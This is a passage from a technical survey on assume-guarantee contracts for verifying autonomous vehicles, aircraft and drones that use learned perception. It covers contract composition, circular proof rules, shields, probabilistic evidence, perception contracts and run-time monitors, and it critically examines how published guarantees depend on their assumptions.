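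At a distance of 30 m, the estimator's error is at most 1.5 m, which meets the controller's assumption. At 50 m, the error can reach 2.5 m, which violates that assumption, and the vehicle could then stop anywhere even though both components satisfy their contracts. The error is certain to stay within 2 m only if 0.05d ≤ 2, or d ≤ 40. In terms of d and s alone, the system's contract therefore assumes d ≤ 40, a limit that appears in neither component's contract, and guarantees s ≤ 0.05d + 1.

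Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, explain where the formula comes from. The composition of two contracts is the most refined contract that meets two conditions. First, any two components that satisfy their own contracts together satisfy the combined one. Second, in any environment the combined contract accepts, each of these components helps provide the conditions the other assumes.

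Composition also preserves refinement. If developers retrain the estimator and show that it still satisfies its original contract, or a contract that refines the original, the analysis of the rest of the vehicle remains valid.

### The basic proof rule

The simplest way to use contracts in a proof is the assume-guarantee rule. If M₁ satisfies a property P under assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. In symbols, M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P and M₂ ⊆ A imply M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ P. Any behaviour of the combined system is a behaviour of M₂, so it lies in A. It is also a behaviour of M₁, and all behaviours of M₁ that lie in A also lie in P.

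Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose this approach for a car whose neural network recognises traffic lights. The car must stop within three seconds when the light is red. M₁ is the braking system and vehicle, whose contract is to stop within three seconds if the network outputs "red". M₂ is the network, which must output "red" for images of red lights. Standard tools can then check M₁ without analysing the network.

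The difficulty is showing that M₂ satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a network contract that covers only regions around known images where a solver has confirmed that the label stays the same. The contract assumes that the input lies in one of these regions, so they recommend wrapping the network in a run-time guard that detects other inputs and triggers a fail-safe action.

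### When each component relies on the other

In a closed loop, components often rely on each other's guarantees. For example, an aircraft may taxi along a runway using a camera network. The network was trained on images taken near the centre line, so its contract guarantees an error of at most 1 m only while the aircraft is within 8 m of the line. The steering controller keeps the aircraft within 8 m only if the network's error is at most 1 m. The basic rule does not apply because neither component delivers its guarantee unconditionally.

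Two components can each satisfy a contract that assumes the other's guarantee without either guarantee holding. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives an example with two programs and two variables, x and y, which both start at 0. One program waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. The first program's contract is that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and the second's is that y eventually becomes 1 if x does. Both programs satisfy their contracts, but they can wait for each other forever, leaving x and y at 0.

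The aircraft is different because its guarantees are safety properties and the dependence goes back in time. The network's error at each step depends on the aircraft's current position, which depends on earlier estimates. If the controller corrects half of the estimated offset at each step, the offset after the step is at most half the previous offset plus half the error. If the aircraft starts within 8 m of the line, the first error is at most 1 m, so the next offset is at most 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 m. This is within 8 m, so the next error is also at most 1 m, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

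In general, if any guarantee failed, there would be a first step at which one did. Everything the responsible component relied on would have held until then, so that component would have violated its own contract. This argument requires safety properties, because their violations happen at a definite step. In Rushby's example, there is no step at which "x eventually becomes 1" fails.

The dependence must also include a delay. The network may rely on the aircraft's current position if the controller relies only on earlier estimates. McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, requires at least one such delay in every cycle of assumptions. Without a delay, the position and the estimate could both be wrong at the same step without either component breaking its contract, because each error would violate the other component's assumption.

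Rushby describes a real system of this kind, the Time-Triggered Architecture, whose computers must keep their clocks synchronised and agree on which of them are working. Synchronisation in each round depends on the agreement reached in the previous round, which depends on synchronisation in the round before that.

Liveness properties can sometimes depend on each other safely too. McMillan proves that every instruction in a certain processor design eventually finishes, even though instructions in different units may wait for each other's results. The proof works because an instruction only waits for instructions that entered the processor earlier, an ordering that Rushby's two programs lack.

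Rushby checked McMillan's rule with a theorem prover and found it sound, but it is incomplete, so some correct systems cannot be proved correct with it. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, present a circular rule that is both sound and complete. Maier (2003), in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete*, proves that no compositional rule of this type can be both, so his definition of "compositional" is presumably narrower. Incompleteness is much less serious for a designer than unsoundness, because it can only leave a safe system without a proof.

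### Satisfying a contract when its assumption is false

A component automatically satisfies its contract in any behaviour where the assumption is false, which is called vacuous satisfaction. If the obstacle is 70 m away and the estimator's contract assumes a distance of at most 60 m, an estimate that is wrong by 40 m does not violate the contract. If the assumption A is empty, every component satisfies the contract, including one that outputs random numbers.

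The algebra offers some protection against this. A supplier could make a contract easier to satisfy by adding the assumption that the road is dry, but the new contract would not refine the old one, because refinement never allows a narrower assumption. If no component meets an assumption, composition also carries it into the system's contract, as with the 40 m limit. The assumptions that remain there are about the outside world, such as the weather or the behaviour of other drivers, and the algebra cannot establish that the world meets them.

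### A shield written as a contract

Shields also have contracts, though their designers rarely write them out in full. The table sets out the contract for a shield that allows the vehicle any command after which braking can still prevent a collision. It also shows the corresponding conditions for a braking filter that Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) analysed in *ScenicProver*, using a simulated car following another car. The speeds and distances for this filter are in the simulation's own units.

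| Line of the contract | Shield for a fixed obstacle | Braking filter behind another car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The vehicle can still stop in time: d ≥ v²/16. | The gap is larger than a set buffer, and the car is stationary. |
| Model | The obstacle does not move. | Both cars' speeds stay between 0 and 5.4 and change by −0.9 to +0.5 per step. |
| Sensing | The measured distance and speed are correct. | The distance estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, and the speed reading is exact. |
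| Actuation | Full braking immediately gives at least 8 m/s². | Full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 per step until the car stops. |
| Timing | The shield checks and applies a command every 0.1 s. | The filter commands full braking in the same step as the reading that requires it. |
| Guarantee | The vehicle never hits the obstacle. | The gap always stays above 5. |
| Completeness of the specification | Hitting this obstacle is the only harm that matters. | Getting too close to the car ahead is the only harm that matters. |

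Neither column contains an assumption about the learned controller, so the guarantee still holds after the controller is retrained. Each line that is listed needs supporting evidence. The brake manufacturer might provide it for the actuation line, and the software team for the timing line. For a probabilistic shield, the model line must also include the transition probabilities or the ranges they lie in. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the sensing line is a claim about a learned component.

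The earlier crash on a wet road did not violate the shield's contract, because the brakes delivered less than 8 m/s² and the contract's assumption about actuation was therefore false.

The last line concerns whether G includes everything people care about, so it is not part of A. A vehicle that brakes hard and is hit from behind has still satisfied its contract. No tool can check G against requirements that nobody has written down.

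### Calculating contracts with Pacti

Composing contracts by hand quickly becomes impractical because each operation makes the formulas longer. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool that keeps them short by removing internal variables, such as the estimation error e in the vehicle example. The tool returns a contract that refers only to the system's inputs and outputs. This contract may be slightly weaker than the exact composition, but the system still satisfies it.

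Pacti originally handled only linear inequalities, such as e ≤ 0.05d. It also rejects a pair of components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so the induction for the taxiing aircraft would need a separate proof. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) applies the same algebra to specifications in GR(1), the fragment of temporal logic used for some shields' assumptions about progress.

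Pacti can also calculate what a missing component has to deliver. Suppose the whole system must satisfy (A, G) and an existing part satisfies (A′, G′). The contract for the missing part, called the quotient, is

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

The missing part may rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee. It must ensure that the system's guarantee and the existing part's assumption hold. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the same operation to specify delegated work.

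Incer and colleagues used the quotient to derive requirements for a network that recognises pedestrians at a crosswalk. They required the car to behave correctly with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where the distance d lies between 1 and 10. If the network recognises a share r of pedestrians, the existing controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622. Setting this at or above the required probability gives

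r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The controller's contract also assumes that r is at least 0.6. The network must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. These numbers illustrate the method, but a car that only just met them would not be safe, because the required probability of correct behaviour is only 0.89 at a distance of 1 and falls to 0 at a distance of 10.

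### Adding up probabilities

Few components, especially learned ones, are certain to satisfy their contracts. ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, combines evidence from simulation tests, computer-checked proofs and stated assumptions. Each piece of evidence has a probability p, which is a lower bound on how often a run satisfies the contract, and a confidence c, which is the chance that the procedure gives a correct bound.

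If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold in the same run with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is the same as adding the failure probabilities. If one component fails in at most 4% of runs and another in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 5% of runs. The failures do not have to be independent, because the chance that at least one occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

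ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels c₁ and c₂, which requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If an engineer calculated both bounds from the same simulation runs, one unlucky sample could distort both. A designer who cannot assume independence can use c₁ + c₂ − 1 instead. With two confidence levels of 99.9%, both methods give about 99.8%. With ten levels of 95%, multiplying gives about 60%, while the more cautious method gives 50%.

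When a designer relies on backups, it matters whether their failures are independent. If two sensors each fail in 1% of runs and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of runs. But if the same fog blinds both, they could fail together in up to 1% of runs.

The simulated car measures the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three values are within 0.1 of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera system outputs. Vin and colleagues proved this with the proof assistant Lean, assuming the two sensor guarantees.

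This proof covered 35% of the simulated scenes, so they could spend all eight hours of testing on the rest. The perception system satisfied its contract with a probability of at least 95.59%, at 99.9% confidence. They assumed a probability of 99% for the brakes, at the same confidence. The car therefore keeps its distance with a probability of at least 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. When they tested perception in all conditions instead, eight hours of testing gave only 91.55%.

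However much Vin and colleagues tested the perception system, the total could not exceed the 99% they assumed for the brakes. The proof and testing also cover only the simulated system, and they leave differences between simulation and reality to future work.

The other example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must keep its distance from the wall and the floor but approach them whenever it is far away. Proofs covered 53% of the scenes, and the drone passed all 1,738 simulations of the others. This raised the lower bound after eight hours from 99.61% to 99.81%. The Lean proofs for the car had taken a long time to write by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the coding tool could not produce a false theorem, but the contracts still have to express what the designers want.

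These probabilities also include vacuous satisfaction, because ScenicProver counts a run as satisfying the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumptions about the car and the traffic around it failed in 3% of runs, the result of 94.59% would imply only that the car keeps its distance in at least 91.59% of all runs.

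## Contracts for learned perception

The contract for the vehicle's shield assumes that the measured distance is correct. No camera network satisfies this assumption, and nobody can formally specify "sees correctly" to use instead. But the controller's proof only requires a statement about how the network's output relates to the true state, for example that the estimated distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 2 m.

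Such a statement translates into a safety margin. At 20 m/s, the decision module in the Simplex design accepts any command if the gap is at least about 27.8 m. If the sensor may overstate the gap by 2 m, a reading of 27.8 m could mean a true gap of 25.8 m, and after another 0.1 s of full acceleration the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The decision module therefore has to subtract 2 m from every reading, which raises the switching distance to 29.8 m. The proof still holds, because the true gap is at least 27.8 m whenever the module accepts an arbitrary command. Readings that are too low need no margin, since they only make the vehicle brake early. When the reading is accurate, the margin makes the vehicle brake 2 m, or 0.1 s, sooner than necessary.

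Engineers can look for a suitable statement in two ways. They can use the controller and the machine's motion to calculate which estimates would keep the system safe, without examining the network. Or they can measure the network's errors, fit a bound to them and check whether the controller tolerates errors within that bound.

### Calculating the weakest assumption

A uniform limit of 2 m is stricter than safety requires. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 100 m away, a reading of 40 m or 300 m does no harm, because the vehicle can still stop whatever command it carries out in the next 0.1 s. If the decision module accepts every command at readings of 29.8 m or more and otherwise brakes fully, then at this speed the reading only has to be below 29.8 m whenever the true gap is below 27.8 m. This is the weakest assumption, meaning that it admits exactly the sensors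 with which no advanced controller could cause a collision.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate such assumptions automatically for models with a finite number of states. They divide the system into two halves. One contains the controller and the machine's motion, and the other contains the camera and the network. The first half passes true positions to the second, which passes estimates back. They first check that the system is safe with perfect estimates, which rules out faults in the controller itself. Then they allow the estimates to take any value and analyse the first half alone:

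1. Add an error state for violations of the safety property, and hide every event except new true positions and new estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state can lead to an error through a hidden event or a change in the true position, mark it as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the violation at that point.
3. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events could lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
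4. Allow every sequence that the controller and machine could never produce, since it needs no restriction.
5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it.

The resulting automaton accepts exactly the sequences of true positions and estimates for which the machine stays safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption. The calculation resembles the one for a classical shield, but it restricts estimates instead of actions.

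Their case study is a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet, a camera network with 24 layers, estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. In the coarsest version of the model, there are three positions (left, near the centre and right) and three headings, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller has three commands, and three of the nine estimates lead to each command. The calculation gives these requirements:

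| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre, straight ahead | any | 9 |
| Near the centre, heading left | straight on, turn right | 6 |
| Near the centre, heading right | straight on, turn left | 6 |
| Left of the line, straight ahead | straight on, turn right | 6 |
| Right of the line, straight ahead | straight on, turn left | 6 |
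| Left of the line, heading left | turn right | 3 |
| Right of the line, heading right | turn left | 3 |

Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and heading further right. The estimate "near the centre, heading right" is wrong about the position but acceptable, because it leads to the necessary left turn. Requiring the network to always be correct would allow only one estimate in each row.

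Engineers can test these requirements on individual images for which they know the true position. A network that met all of them on every image would satisfy the weakest assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove for a real camera and network, so they also turn the assumption into a run-time monitor.

### A monitor that uses only the estimates

The monitor cannot observe the true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues repeat the calculation with the true positions hidden. For the coarsest model, this produces a monitor with 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. For a model with 101 positions and 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft. The calculation for this larger model took 82 seconds on a laptop.

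The monitor can work without true positions because the model aircraft starts from a known position and each command has only one outcome. The past estimates determine the past commands, which determine where the aircraft is now. A real aircraft that moved this predictably would not need a camera to taxi. If the model included wind, the same history could leave the aircraft in several places, and the monitor would have to reject any estimate that is unsafe in at least one of them, so it would intervene more often. In some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to guarantee safety.

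The proof covers every possible network, because the monitor stops the run before an unacceptable estimate can do damage. How often the monitor has to step in depends on the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and used them to build a probabilistic model of the whole system. As runs get longer, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1, though it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The model treats an intervention as the end of the run. A real aircraft would still be moving, so it would need a verified fallback such as braking to a standstill.

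### Fitting a contract to the network's errors

The weakest assumption describes what the controller needs, but not whether a particular network provides it or in what weather. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from the network's measured errors instead. Their perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

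- **Conformance:** in every state and environment the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement even if the estimate can be any value in M(x).

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. A crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough. Larger sets of allowed perception outputs make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

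Li and colleagues look for a balance with the following loop:

1. Draw states and environments at random, run the network on the resulting images and record its estimates.
2. Fit a function for the centre of M(x), and another for a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the samples.
3. Calculate all the states the system could reach if each estimate could lie anywhere in M(x).
4. If all these states are safe, stop, because the contract is proved correct. If at some moment none of them is safe, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
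5. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fit a new contract.

They prove that the loop always ends with a contract or a counterexample, under two main conditions. The fitted sets must shrink towards the network's actual outputs as the range of environments shrinks, and the system must not be exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

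The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency can lie above the true one. For the frequency to be at most ε too high, with confidence 1 − δ, the designer needs

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is about 34,500. Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before anyone draws the samples. The loop counts how many samples fall within a contract that it has just fitted to those same samples, so the true conformance could be somewhat lower than the formula suggests. Results on fresh data are therefore more convincing.

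### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

The first case study is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds particular points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the touchdown point. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

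After 12 rounds of refinement, the loop found a contract it could prove correct. The safe region is irregular, and a designer would have had trouble guessing its limits. It leaves out many conditions with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15, as well as a patch of nearly normal brightness, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare hides the runway points. At the same sun angles, however, the region includes brightness from 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light. In a separate test of the method, six rounds of refinement left 62,638 of 80,000 samples, or 78%. The proof needed twice as many rounds, so it presumably covers a smaller share of the original conditions.

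The network's estimates lay within the contract for 92.4% of the samples. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the region the proof covers. All 30 met the requirement, and 98.6% of their roughly 30,000 estimates lay within the contract. Outside the region, 8 of 10 simulated landings failed, so most of the conditions the loop had removed were actually dangerous. For a second set of starting positions, the loop found a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulations from those positions failed.

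The safety theorem requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but even at 98.6% conformance, an average of about 14 estimates per landing fell outside it. The proof therefore shows that a network that always conforms would land safely, but not that the actual network would. The direct evidence for the actual network is the 30 successful landings, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% at 95% confidence. The controller apparently tolerates occasional bad estimates, but the contract does not specify how many it can tolerate or how inaccurate they can be.

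The gap is wider in the second case study, a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying light and fog. Its position estimates are much less reliable, so Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance. After 23 refinements of the environment, the contract covered 72.4% of the samples, and the proof applied to conditions close to clear air and normal light. All 20 test flights in those conditions succeeded, with 93.6% of estimates within the contract, while 19 of 20 flights in other conditions failed. The contract evidently helped separate good conditions from bad ones, even though the network was far from meeting the theorem's requirements.

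### Working back from an estimate to the true state

A perception contract starts from the true state, which makes it suitable for proofs and tests. During operation, however, the controller has only the estimate. An inverse perception contract maps that estimate to a set of possible true states. For the vehicle, a reading of 29.8 m would imply that the true gap is at least 27.8 m.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a contract for a real quadcopter that has to find and land on a small pad. The quadcopter estimates the pad's position from a printed marker in its camera image. Most of the error occurs because the image lags behind the separate system that tracks the quadcopter, so faster flight makes the estimate worse. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid that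 should contain the pad's true position. Training penalizes ellipsoids that miss the true position or are unnecessarily large.

The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. Otherwise, it moves closer and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that trusted every estimate failed in nine of ten.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the ellipsoid contains the true position, the motors switch off inside the target area. They also give a statistical bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the true position. One term in that bound grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to training examples. The connections between the two hidden layers alone have 8,192 weights, more than the 5,000 examples, so the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything here. In tests, the ellipsoid missed in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun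 and colleagues increased the camera's lag without retraining, the rate rose in stages to 11.05%. The learned contract describes one network with one camera setting, and a seemingly minor change to the software can invalidate it.

### Correcting estimates during operation

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct estimates before they reach an existing controller. A simulated car must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, using one network to detect cars and another to detect lane markings. A third network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, produces a set of possible true states for each estimate. The correction module picks the riskiest state in this set and passes the corresponding values to the controller. Subtracting 2 m from every distance reading is a simple version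 of this.

Their theorem guarantees safety under three main conditions. The controller must be safe with perfect estimates, the set must always contain the true state, and the measure of risk must order the states so that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The third condition is plausible for braking, since a command that prevents a collision at 20 m also prevents one at 30 m. It is more doubtful for steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, the two positions have a similar risk, but a sharp left turn that is safe near the right edge is unsafe near the left edge.

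Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of three roads, six types of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect estimates, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used the networks' estimates. The correction preserved safety in those nine and restored it in 33 of the other 45, or 73%. On average, the corrected car took 2.8% longer to finish than a car with perfect estimates.

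They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not contain the true state. On test data, 91.2% of the sets contained it. The choice of controller also seems to matter, because nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, on the same roads and in the same weather. A controller that recovers easily from a wrong estimate may therefore be as valuable as a slightly better inverse contract.

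### From a confusion matrix to the probability of an accident

If a network violates its contract in a few per cent of cases, estimating the probability of an accident requires information beyond the contract, such as a confusion matrix. This table counts, for each true class, how often the network gave each answer. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of that answer for that class. These probabilities, the controller's response to each answer and the machine's motion together define a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Standard software can then calculate the probability of reaching an error.

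The probabilistic model that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for the coarse version of the taxiing aircraft shows how the calculation works. Near the centre line, the network classifies the aircraft's position correctly in 96.2% of cases. But when the aircraft is heading straight ahead, the network misclassifies the heading as left in 30.4% of cases. Combining the position and heading probabilities gives a 29.4% chance of an unnecessary right turn. That turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right, where only a left turn is safe. The network is fully correct in that situation only 31% of the time, but 74.3% of its outputs lead to a left turn. The other 25.7% lead to an error. Without the monitor, the chance of this error within two steps is 0.294 × 0.257, or about 7.6%. The figure is so high partly because each turn in this coarse model moves the aircraft across a third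 of the taxiway.

A single matrix can also hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate matrix for each condition and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one of them. For two scenarios in a row, they calculated the highest probability of an error, assuming that the aircraft starts near the centre line and heading straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%:

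| Lighting | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 |

The combined matrix overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it considerably in the dark. A designer with only the last row might reject the system, although restricting it to daylight would remove most of the risk.

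### Conditions in an unknown order

Designers often cannot predict the order in which conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a requirement on the probabilities of the different positions at the start of a scenario. If the requirement holds before a scenario, it must also hold afterwards for the runs that have not ended in an error. If the probability of an error in each scenario is then at most ε, the probability after k scenarios in any order is at most

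1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright scenarios alone, a suitable requirement has ε = 0.01, so the probability of an error over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after only five scenarios. The formula is correct in both cases, but the second bound is too high to help a designer much.

The same rule works better for parts of their second case study, a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from laser measurements. On straight sections, ε is 0, so the car can drive any number of them without error. The error probability is at most 0.069 for four right turns in a row and 0.338 for four left turns. Watson and colleagues suggest that a designer could accept the car for clockwise tracks and improve it before using it on anticlockwise ones.

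These calculations are mathematically sound if the confusion matrices are correct, but the matrices come from tests, and Watson and colleagues treat the observed frequencies as exact. A cautious designer could replace them with confidence intervals, as robust shields do. The model also assumes that the probability of each estimate depends only on the lighting and the current position class, not on earlier errors. But consecutive camera images are very similar, and a shadow that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next. Several errors in a row can therefore be much more likely than the model predicts. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the high probabilities they report because their models simplify the real systems.

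### Learned models in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof but replaces the camera with a second network, called a perception surrogate. Engineers train the surrogate to produce the image the camera would take in a given state. The surrogate, the perception network and the controller then form a single calculation from state to command, which existing verification tools can analyse in principle.

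Earlier surrogates were often generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN varies its images using random numbers that have no physical meaning, so an engineer could not tell which lighting conditions are covered by a proof for every random number between −1 and 1. GANs are also large and hard to verify.

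Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead train a surrogate with a few extra inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and the extra inputs adjust its appearance. Given a range for each quantity, a proof can cover every combination of values within those ranges. The surrogate uses only operations that verification tools can handle, and it trains in less than a minute. It reproduced unseen images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

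To verify the resulting system, they divide the possible starting states into small cells. For each cell, they simulate many runs to look for a violation. If they find none, they calculate bounds on all the states the system could reach. Where the bounds are too loose to prove safety, they split the problem into smaller parts, analyse several steps together or work backwards from the unsafe states.

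On an emergency-braking task with a GAN as the surrogate, this procedure resolved every cell, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved. On a version with colour images, for which nobody had reported verification results, it resolved more than 80% with the new surrogate. A cell counts as resolved if the procedure proves it safe or finds a violation, so these figures are not the share of starting states proved safe.

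The proofs apply to the real system only if the surrogate can produce the images the camera would take, or images that lead to the same commands. Akinwande and colleagues trained their surrogate on simulated images, so it stands in for a simulator's camera, which may differ from a real one. Their comparison with unseen images measures visual similarity, but a controller can react differently to two images that look almost the same. The proof is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it allows the lighting to change arbitrarily between steps. It covers fog or a dirty lens only if the surrogate has an input for them and was trained on suitable images to reproduce their effects.

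## What happens when a contract's assumption is false

At 20 m/s, the decision module in the vehicle's Simplex design accepts any command if the gap is at least 27.8 m. This threshold assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². Suppose a wet road halves that to 4 m/s². At 27.8 m, the module accepts full acceleration, and 0.1 s later the vehicle is travelling at 20.3 m/s with 25.8 m left. The module then commands full braking, but v² = 20.3² − 2 × 4 × 25.8 ≈ 206, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

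A sensor error beyond the contract's limit can also cause a crash. If the contract allows the sensor to overstate the gap by up to 2 m, the module accepts full acceleration at a reading of 29.8 m. If the error is 3 m, the true gap is 26.8 m, and only 24.8 m remain after the next 0.1 s. Even on a dry road, the vehicle needs 25.8 m to stop from 20.3 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

The proof remains valid in both cases but covers neither. The system satisfies its contract vacuously, and the vehicle has still crashed.

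### What published guarantees assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes abstract guarantees, which are about a model, from operational guarantees, which are about a real machine. An abstract guarantee becomes operational only if the assumptions hold for the actual machine and its surroundings.

They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, then sorted the assumptions under 14 tags in four categories. One assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are of 637 tags:

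| Category | Share | What it covers | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | simplifications, accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | Constant deceleration describes braking accurately. |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, people, faults, fixed tools such as simulators | The obstacle does not move. |
| Physical | 18.7% | physics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | Full braking gives at least 8 m/s². |
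| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensing and perception | The sensor overstates the gap by at most 2 m. |

The two neural-network tags account for only about 4% of the total. Perception assumptions also have a smaller share among safety guarantees than among feasibility or performance guarantees, although missing an obstacle is clearly a safety problem.

These shares measure how often researchers state an assumption, not necessarily how often their systems depend on it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin acknowledge that they may have counted some sensing assumptions under their broad "system abstraction" tag, and that page limits may have led researchers to omit others. They also excluded papers without obvious guarantees, so their sample probably over-represents modelling and verification. Still, engineers who want to use a published guarantee will often have to work out the sensing assumptions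 themselves.

### Errors in the states the machine actually visits

A clearly stated assumption can still rest on misleading measurements. Engineers often measure a network's error rate on recorded images, but in the closed loop, the network's own estimates influence which images it receives next. The resulting change in inputs is called closed-loop distribution shift.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft's network violates its contract in 1% of images taken near the centre line and 20% of those taken near the runway edge. If 99% of the recorded images come from near the centre line, the measured violation rate is about 1.2%. If the network's errors then cause the aircraft to spend a fifth of its time near the edge, the violation rate in operation is 4.8%.

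Chakraborty and Bansal found this pattern of errors when they tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. They calculated the starting states from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, once with the network's estimates and once with perfect ones. The network added failures mainly near the runway's edges. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centre, it most needed a good correction, but little of the runway was in the image and the estimates were especially poor.

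From certain positions in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied successfully when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to cause the error. Further along the runway, the aircraft failed only at night, because darkness obscured the centre line. A contract that assumed daylight would have excluded the second failure but not the first.

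Random simulation took 145 runs on average to produce the marking failure once. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss it about half the time.

A learned wrapper can have the same problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety filter that relies on a critic, a network that estimates how safe an action is. Standard training mostly uses the cautious actions of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag that the robot is supposed to move. In operation, the critic has to judge actions that were rare in its training data, such as dragging the bag across a table.

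### Small failure rates over many frames

An error rate that looks negligible for one image can be high for a whole journey. If a network violates its contract with probability 0.0001 per frame and processes 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames in an hour. If the frames are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

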